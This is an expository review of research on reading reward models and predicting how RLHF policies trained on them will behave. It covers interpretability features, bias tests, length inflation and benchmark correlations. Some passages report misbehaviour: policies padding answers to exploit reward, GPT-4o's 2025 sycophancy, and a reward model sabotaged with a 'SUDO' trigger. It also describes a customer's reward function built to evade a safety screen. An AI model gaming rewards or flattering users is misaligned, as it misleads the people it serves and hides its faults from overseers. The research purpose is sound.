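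$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

The score rises by w·d_i points for each unit of feature i. Once the autoencoder exists, we can compute w·d_i from the stored numbers without running the reward model. In the tiny example, if d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (0.8, −0.6), then w·d₁ = 0.4 and w·d₂ = 2.2. An answer with f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1 gets 1.2 points from the first feature and 2.2 from the second, for a total of 3.4, as before.

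This method comes closer than any other to reading a reward model's preferences directly from its weights, but the autoencoder rebuilds h imperfectly. The formula also holds only for a dictionary learned on the final internal state, because later layers transform an earlier layer's output before it reaches w. The product w·d_i doesn't identify feature i, so researchers collect texts on which the feature is active and look for what they have in common. Nadaf had not yet computed these products for a real reward model, but listed this among the next experiments.

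In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoided the first two limits by building the dictionary into the reward model. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, inserted the encoder half of a sparse autoencoder, and trained a head that computes the score as a weighted sum of the feature activations. Each feature's weight is therefore the number of points the score changes per unit of that feature's activation. After training, GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them. A feature it labeled as calculations and programming had a positive weight, as did one for ethical considerations. Features for derogatory language and for harmful advice had negative weights.

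The design doesn't seem to lower the scores. The version with 4.3 billion parameters reached 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while the full-size Skywork model that Nadaf inspected scored 71.8. This result is also a reason for caution with the reward lens, because half of the layers can evidently learn to hold enough information to rank answers well. A gap that appears 90% of the way through Skywork may mean only that at that point the information takes a form that w can detect.

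To check the weights, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely linked to safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, and scores for everything else hardly changed. The rise was certain in advance, because the score is a weighted sum and the feature is active on those answers. The test was useful because it showed that the feature was almost inactive elsewhere, as its name implied.

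A feature's name can be correct and still mislead someone who wants to predict capability. Another feature with a positive weight responds to numerical problem-solving. Two of the published texts that activate it multiply the specific heat of water, 4.18 J/g°C, by a temperature rise of 12°C. One ends with 2,496 joules and the other with 2,508. They look like answers to the same question, and for 50 grams of water only 2,508 is right. The feature's positive weight therefore raises the reward for writing that looks like a calculation, whether or not the result is correct. Other features presumably help separate right from wrong, since this reward model does much better than chance on mathematics in RewardBench 2. Someone who saw only the positive weight on "calculations" could not tell whether training would improve a language model's arithmetic or just make it calculate more often.

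### Do the features have the effects their names suggest?

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) was an early attempt to answer this. Riggs and Brinkmann trained autoencoders, each with 32,000 features, on six layers of a reward model based on GPT-J, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. They used a fast approximation to pick out 300 features that seemed to affect the score most, then removed each one and measured the actual change. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

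Riggs and Brinkmann also wrote their own prompts to test what the features implied. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score a lot, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Web addresses lowered it. Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the gap in score, so the features explained only some of the preference. Features for film titles and famous names also looked important, but none of the prompts they wrote could exploit them.

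In the comments on the post, one reader searched the training data, a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, for the start of a web address. It appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. The reward model had apparently learned a real pattern in the data, though one that is wrong in about one in six of these pairs. Another reader asked whether reading the highest-scoring answers would have revealed the same habits, since developers already find biases such as a preference for length that way. Riggs replied that features can isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also remove its final full stop without noticing, and the features would show that. He didn't compare the two approaches directly. He also suspects that most of the features come from pretraining and that preference data only adjusts their effect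 on the score, which would fit with later evidence that reward models inherit biases in values from pretraining.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a stronger check. They changed the training data according to what the features implied and retrained the reward model. They began with reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They compared each feature's activity in preferred and rejected answers, then had GPT-4o rate how relevant the features with the largest differences were to safety. This left 32 features, which they used to score every pair in the training data. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. The table gives the larger model's accuracy after retraining on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

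| Reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5% of pairs, at random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% of pairs, by difference in reward | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5% of pairs, by safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Choosing pairs by their features harmed safety the most and did not harm chat, so the features were specific to safety. In a smaller test, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of one safety feature by five. This raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat pairs.

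A feature's sign still needs careful interpretation. The method classes a feature as negative if it is more active in rejected answers, which depends on the preference data and doesn't involve w. One negative feature is labelled "harmful or unsafe content", yet GPT-4o's explanation of it is about avoiding harm and promoting respect. In one example, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred answer explains how, and the rejected one refuses because the request isn't "safe or positive". The feature may therefore respond to needless refusals as well as to unsafe content, so an inspector who relied on the label alone could wrongly predict which behaviour will decline.

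Some features raise or lower scores only because of superficial wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for cases where a change that preserves an answer's meaning reverses the reward model's preference. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the better answer gives 2 August 1776 and the worse one gives 4 July. The preference flips when the better answer ends with a warning that it may be misleading and the worse one ends with an assurance that it is helpful and safe. Other tests replace a few words with synonyms, or use a reward model sabotaged so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

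In the study, a classifier trained on the differences in feature activity between the two answers detects such reversals far better than one that uses the raw internal states. Suppressing the features that the altered texts activate most also corrects many of the wrong preferences, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* claims in its abstract that the corrections carry over to tasks outside the examples used to find them. But the method needs altered texts to identify which features to watch, and someone who has only the weights of a sabotaged reward model and doesn't know the trigger word would not have those texts.

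### Neurons that serve two objectives

If separate parts of a reward model handled separate goals, an inspector could study each part alone and add up the effects. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested for this separation in 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained each architecture separately on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, and both together. For each goal, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity on the matching data.

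About half of the neurons in the two sets belonged to both, compared with the 30% expected from randomly selecting the same number of neurons per layer. When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the shared neurons in models trained on both goals, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one goal never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap in accuracy loss.

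They then copied the shared neurons' activity from a single-goal model into the model trained on both goals. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the helpful model and activity from the harmless model usually moved accuracy in opposite directions, whereas activity copied from random neurons more often moved it in the same direction. Helpfulness tasks showed little sign of a conflict. The two goals therefore seem to compete for some of the same neurons, at least in models this small. Training on both goals also lost much of what the separate models had learned. The combined model correctly judged only 57% of the helpfulness cases that at least one single-goal model got right. Even a perfect understanding of each single-goal model would not have shown how the combined model would score answers.

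### From a feature's weight to a trained model's behaviour

"This feature raises the score" and "a trained model will show more of this feature" are different claims, and the covariance formula shows what separates them. Suppose the reward is an exact weighted sum of features, as in Zhang and colleagues' design, with a_j the weight of feature j and z_j its activity. For one prompt, the first-order change in the average activity of feature i is

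$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, r)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(a_i\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)\Big)$$

The formula's weights come from the reward model, while its variances and covariances come from the base model's answers. If a feature never varies among those answers, the formula predicts no change in it, however large its weight. For example, the reward model that Riggs and Brinkmann studied gives "Thank you. No problem!" a high score, but training can't reinforce adding that phrase to factual answers if the language model never does so.

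Training can make a feature rarer even when the reward model gives it a positive weight. Suppose a reward model gives +1 per unit of shown working and −2 per unit of length, and both features have a variance of 1 among a base model's answers. If working and length have a covariance of 0.8, the change in shown working is (1 − 2 × 0.8)/β = −0.6/β. In a second base model, which shows its working more concisely, the covariance is 0.2, so the same weights increase shown working by (1 − 2 × 0.2)/β = 0.6/β. A feature's weight does determine how training changes the odds between two answers that differ only in that feature, but real answers usually differ in many features at once.

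For a capability c, such as correctness, the same substitution gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(c, r)=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z_j)$$

Each term is the reward for a feature multiplied by the feature's covariance with correctness in one particular language model's answers. Static analysis can determine the rewards and show which are too small to matter, but it cannot determine the covariances.

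None of these studies checked its readings by training a language model against the reward model it had inspected. Shi and colleagues came closest, but they retrained only the reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova limited their work to reward models, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves policy training to future work. Nadaf proposes training a reward model with one quality left out of its evaluation, using the library to predict which quality will decline in a policy, and then running PPO to see whether it does. He also proposes removing a concept such as agreement from w, and asks whether a language model trained on the edited scores would become less agreeable.

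## What can be learned by scoring chosen texts?

An inspector can also study only a reward model's scores and ignore its internals. This works for any reward function, even one that runs on somebody else's server. Choosing the texts is the hard part, because nobody can score every possible answer, and two answers that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

### Scoring every one-word answer

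Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided having to choose which answers to score by limiting answers to a single token. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gave about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench.

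Because the search covers every token, it finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, including ones nobody would think to try. A Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters gave its highest score to "LOVE" and a very high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crime. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data.

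The scores also depend on things that have little to do with the question. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking did not simply reverse, and a few tokens, such as "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best thing and the worst. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This is partly because positive words are more common in English. With the emotional tone of the words held constant, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

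A trained language model won't necessarily produce the top-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues looked at the first tokens that fine-tuned language models were most likely to produce for such a prompt, and found mostly ordinary openings such as "The" and "A". They note that a different prompt might have given more comparable answers, but the result fits the formula for the optimum, in which a high reward multiplies a token's original probability, which may have been tiny.

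### Preferences inherited from an earlier language model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, which we call its ancestor. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" came from the ancestor. They used the same ten reward models to score 263 words from a list that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They scored the words using 54 prompts, half about good things and half about bad ones.

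For the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages, in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

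Published reward models also differ in developer, size and training data, so this comparison can't prove that the ancestor is responsible. In the earlier study, the ancestor on its own accounted for 27% of the variance in how similarly two models ranked the tokens, but most of that could also be explained by the models' positions on RewardBench. The three largest Gemma-based models were also the three highest-ranked on RewardBench, so the two explanations are hard to separate with only ten models.

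In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues therefore examined the ancestors. On 82 nouns from the list, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to words, before and after instruction tuning. The researchers then used the rearranged formula for the optimum to calculate which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. They weighted this implied reward by the two models' average probability, so that tokens neither model would ever write did not dominate. "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

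They also trained their own reward models from these two ancestors, with identical data and settings. The gap between the resulting models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Switching between two sources of preference data made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. They tried 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from one source and 77,000 from the other, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another developer showed a large gap after more than 630,000, although that developer deliberately preserves the ancestor's ability to write text, which may preserve its values too.

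This matters for prediction when the reward model and the policy share an ancestor. Wang and colleagues used such a pair: both their proxy reward model and their policy started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. As an idealisation, suppose that a reward model's score is a part s learned from preferences plus a small remnant of the base model's own log-probabilities, with weight α. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

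$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The remnant strengthens whatever the base model already favours. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, so a base model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% would end up giving them 77% and 23% of the time, even if annotators had no preference between them. The tendency to score common words highly is consistent with such a remnant, and Christian and colleagues suggest that it may come from pretraining.

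A reward model with the same ancestor as the policy therefore carries some information about the base model, and an inspector could read an unexplained preference as a hint about the base model's habits. The hint is weak because the evidence covers only how single words rank against each other. It does not show whether the base model's polished answers tend to be correct, which determined whether accuracy rose or fell in the example with two language models. Fine-tuning between the shared ancestor and the base model also changes the base model's habits.

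### Why one rewrite is not enough

To learn how a reward model treats an attribute of longer answers, such as politeness, an inspector could compare the average scores of answers with and without it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) refined this comparison by using GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts in 160,800 preference pairs for 19 features, then fitting a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. By this estimate, being harmless raised a text's score by 2.09 points. In an earlier version of the reward model, before it was trained on these pairs, being harmless lowered the score by 0.85 points.

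A regression can hold constant only the features that someone has labelled. If harmless answers contain fewer typos, and nobody has labelled typos, the estimated effect of harmlessness includes the penalty for typos.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat the problem as an experiment. They define the effect of an attribute as the average change in score when an answer gains the attribute and nothing else changes:

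$$\text{effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,Y(1))-R(x,Y(0))\big]$$

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. GPT-4o produces the missing version by rewriting the answer, with instructions to change only that attribute. But it also tidies up other things. For example, it nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. A review full of typos that began with "It" scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6. The second began with "It" again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o had removed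 the typos from both rewrites, so comparing them gives the correct difference, zero.

Reber and colleagues then took the reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. The simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

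The double rewrite provably gives a correct estimate on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The side effects must also add a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the attribute under study. This second assumption can fail when a reward model treats two features as alternatives.

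The result can also depend on which texts are rewritten. Reber and colleagues found that the drop in score from making helpful answers unhelpful can differ substantially from the rise from making unhelpful answers helpful. To predict how a reward model will affect a terse language model, an inspector needs to measure the effect of adding detail to terse answers, which may not equal the effect of removing it from detailed ones.

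### Deletion prices

For features that a program can cut out of a text, no language model has to do the rewriting. Wang and colleagues delete a feature k, such as all the headers, keep every other character, and call the average fall in score the price of the feature:

$$p_k=\mathbb{E}\big[z(x,y)-z(x,y^{-k})\big]$$

Here y⁻ᵏ is the answer without the feature, and z is the reward model's score in standard deviations. The paper uses the score changes from deleting features in one of its forecasts of how a policy will respond to an edited reward model.

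The prices of single features don't add up. On 18,537 answers from trained policies, deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum. Subtraction gives the average value of each combination relative to the same answers with neither kind of formatting:

| Formatting left in the answer | Score relative to none |
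|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| List markers only | 0.311 |
| Headers and bold only | 0.457 |
| Both | 0.485 |

Using either headers and bold text or list markers earns most of the reward available for formatting, so adding the other kind earns little more. In an answer without headers, list markers are worth 0.311, about eleven times the overall estimate of 0.028. The answers in this test already contained an average of about 16 header and bold elements and 15 list markers. A language model that writes plain paragraphs would therefore face much stronger incentives to add formatting than the overall estimates for the two kinds of formatting imply.

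With the same reward model, the average score lost by deleting a feature can also depend on which answers are scored. In one of Wang and colleagues' edited reward models, the loss from deleting list markers was 0.94 lower than in an unedited control on answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. On answers from policies that had trained for 600 steps, it was only 0.20 lower.

We can't measure how much a reward model favors length by removing it from an answer and comparing the scores, because shortening an answer also changes other things about it. Yet researchers have more evidence about what happens to length after training than about any other feature.

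### Did the scores foretell longer answers?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against three reward models. One reward model learned from human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), one from votes on technical questions (Stack), and one from artificial preferences about conversations (RLCD). They measured how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with length, and how long answers were before and after training.

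| Preference data | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |

The last column shows how much the reward rose within groups of answers of similar length. On WebGPT, it barely rose within these groups, so PPO had raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer.

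The correlations correctly predicted the direction of the change, and the reward model with the highest correlation produced the largest percentage growth in answer length. But three cases are too few to establish that higher correlations go with more growth. The order also changes if we measure growth in tokens instead of percentages, since answers grew by 54 tokens on Stack and 35 on RLCD. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, which limited how far they could grow, and we wouldn't have discovered that limit from the reward model's scores.

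Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a rule that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model 56%, 64% and 59% of the time on WebGPT, RLCD and Stack. They preferred models trained with the learned reward 58%, 63% and 58% of the time. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model did little better than chance, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained models.

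Newer reward models' scores still correlate with answer length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for a standard reward model, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 for models whose developers had trained them to avoid length bias. Language models also still learn to exploit this correlation during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a variant that rescales rewards to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A forecast of length from the reward model's scores would therefore also have to account for the training algorithm.

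Reber and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this. When they measured the effect of length by double rewriting, it was much smaller for several leading reward models than in the simple comparison of averages. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of that comparison, yet policies do learn to write longer answers.

The covariance formula explains how both can be true. Suppose that a reward model's scores depend only on detail, and that a language model's more detailed answers are also longer. Adding words without detail would not raise the score, so the causal effect of length is zero. Length still has a positive covariance with reward among the language model's answers, so training makes them longer. RATE removes such correlations because they obscure which attributes affect the reward model's scores, but they help determine how training will change the language model.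 Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the behaviour of a language model trained with it.

### What the checks on GPT-4o missed

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update behind the overly agreeable GPT-4o of April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't publish the weights. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

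Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The new model generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. The company released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

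All these checks examined the trained model. OpenAI could also have tested the reward before training, by scoring pairs of answers that differed only in how much they flattered the user. Such a test would have to use the combined reward, because the effect of flattery on the total depends on how the signals are weighted. If flattery lowered the primary signal by 1 point and raised the user-feedback signal by 2, it would lower the total by 0.7 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but raise it by 0.2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

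A positive result would have warned of sycophancy, but it would not have predicted how sycophantic GPT-4o would become. Someone would also have had to think of testing for flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and still had no evaluation for it, so they could also have left flattery off the list of attributes that such a method requires.

### Screening a reward function with known answers

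When the attribute is known in advance, a test can be very simple. Some companies train language models for customers who supply their own reward function. The company sees only the scores the function returns, not how it works. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way for the company to detect when a reward function would undo a model's safety training.

For a given prompt, the company mixes a few answers it knows to be harmful with the policy's own answers. By default, these known harmful answers make up 6 of a group of 24. The company then compares the average scores of the two sets. If the harmful answers' average is at least as high as that of the policy's answers, the screen flags the group, and training reverses the sign of the group's rewards.

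In simulated tests, the screen missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful reward function had scored. When the customer knew about the screen and tried to evade it, the miss rate rose to as much as 31%. A judge model rated a small Qwen model's harmfulness at 6.8 before training and 28.6 after training without the defence. With the defence, the rating after training was 6.8, and the model learned its legitimate task at least as well as without it.

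The screen does not need access to the reward function's code or weights, but its accuracy depends on the policy's answers, which it uses for comparison. Early in training, it wrongly flagged up to 75% of the groups from harmless tasks. The policy was failing nearly all of these tasks, so its answers scored zero and the harmful answers tied with them. Huang and colleagues point out that these false alarms did little damage, since reversing the sign of a group of zeros changes nothing. The false alarms became rarer as the policy learned to solve the tasks, although the reward function for those tasks did not change.

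## Do reward-model benchmarks predict how the trained model performs?

Most people choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts with good and bad answers. The score doesn't depend on which language model the reward model will train, so people who choose this way are predicting from the reward model alone that a higher-scoring one will produce a better policy.

### How a benchmark scores a reward model

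The usual score is preference accuracy. Each item consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Accuracy is the share of the N items for which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+})>r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]$$

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes most items harder by pairing one right answer with three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with two answers. If a reward model preferred the right answer in 88% of separate two-answer comparisons and its errors were independent, it would rank the right answer first in only 68% of these four-answer items.

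Preference accuracy and best-of-n choices depend only on the order of the reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps, as the formula for the optimum shows. For example, suppose a language model answers a question correctly half the time. A reward model gives every correct answer 0.1, gives 90% of the wrong answers 0, and gives the other wrong answers 2.1. It scores the correct answer higher in 90% of correct-wrong pairs, and best-of-two raises the language model's accuracy from 50% to 70%. Training to the optimum with β = 1 instead lowers it to 39%. If the reward model gave the overrated wrong answers 0.2 instead of 2.1, its preference accuracy and best-of-n choices would stay the same, but training would raise the language model's accuracy to 52%.

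### How well accuracy has predicted results

Five studies have compared preference accuracy with the results of optimisation, and each measured a different outcome.

- Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. Each served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine.
- Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They put their trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.
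- Malik and colleagues tested abilities such as mathematics and coding.
- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, averaged eight tests of ability and conversation.
- Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had a judge model decide whether answers met individual users' criteria.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
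| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Gold reward | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO, 10 policies | Gold reward | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO, 9 policies | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16, no training | Average of 7 tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO, 17 policies | Average of 9 tests | 0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | PPO, one policy each | Average of 8 tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
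| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Judge with user's criteria | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO, 6 policies | Judge with user's criteria | 0.37 |

The correlations from Ma and colleagues are Spearman, which compares rankings, and the rest are Pearson. Malik and colleagues don't report a correlation for PPO, but the scores they publish for each run give one of 0.72.

The correlations are all positive, but they depend heavily on which reward models a study includes. Wen and colleagues deliberately varied quality by reversing labels, which makes differences in accuracy easier to detect than among reward models that developers would seriously consider using. Even so, reward models of similar accuracy produced policies with quite different gold rewards. The study's 90 pairs of gold and proxy rewards came from only ten reward models, so the pairs aren't independent. Prediction was especially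 poor for mathematics under PPO, where accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the policies' results on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.61 for best-of-n.

Frick and colleagues chose nine real reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer, as the rejected one. They then trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues.

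Accuracy on about 16,000 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena predicted the new votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared seven metrics in seven categories of prompt using only these new votes, and the highest of so many correlations tends to be an overestimate. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome of the new votes. That may partly be because they chose nine reward models that had all scored well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences in score may have meant little.

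Before DPO, the language model had an Arena score of 1178. After DPO, the policies scored between 1172 and 1216. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly lower than the original model, though the differences were well within the margin of error. The four included Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model in the experiment, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Nadaf analyzed with his reward lens.

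When Frick and colleagues replaced each reward model's average accuracy across categories with a score from near the bottom of its range, the correlation with the trained model's performance rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Using the low scores fits the theory better than using an average, but the increase is far too small to confirm it with nine policies.

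### A high score that fails in PPO

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of its prompts are human-written and previously unreleased, which reduces the chance that developers tuned their reward models to those prompts.

Malik and colleagues tested the benchmark's scores on one language model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. For best-of-16, they sampled 16 answers to each test prompt and had each of 113 reward models choose one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the chosen answers. When they tried stronger language models, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice to matter much, so the 0.87 correlation applies to a language model that still makes many mistakes.

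They then trained the same language model with PPO against 17 reward models and reported the best checkpoint from each. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. These are some of the results:

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
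| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with reversed labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

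Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers. But PPO training against it improved the language model by only 0.4 points, while training against a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the language model by 6.1 points.

Malik and colleagues identify two kinds of mismatch behind such failures. In the first, the reward model and the policy come from different lineages. The difference can be small. For example, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model and differ only in later training. In the second, the prompts are unfamiliar to the reward model. PPO used prompts from the Tülu data, and reward models trained only on the Skywork data did worse than expected from their scores. Lineage had the larger effect, which persisted when β was lowered from 0.05 to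 0.0325.

Nine of the reward models had neither mismatch and no reversed labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was almost no difference to predict. The correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models comes mainly from the one that scored 6.1, and it drops to 0.21 without that model. Without all three that learned from reversed labels, it is −0.72. The negative value partly reflects the choice of reward models, because the five mismatched ones all had high scores. But someone choosing from the remaining 14 by benchmark score would have picked the one that produced the worst policy.

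The best-of-16 results rule out a simple explanation. PPO started from the same language model that wrote those 16 answers, and the Llama-based reward models ranked them very well. The trouble must come from something else, such as the sizes of the score gaps, the different prompts used in training, or new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes. (Malik and colleagues also point to reward variance, which Razin and colleagues showed can matter as well as accuracy.)

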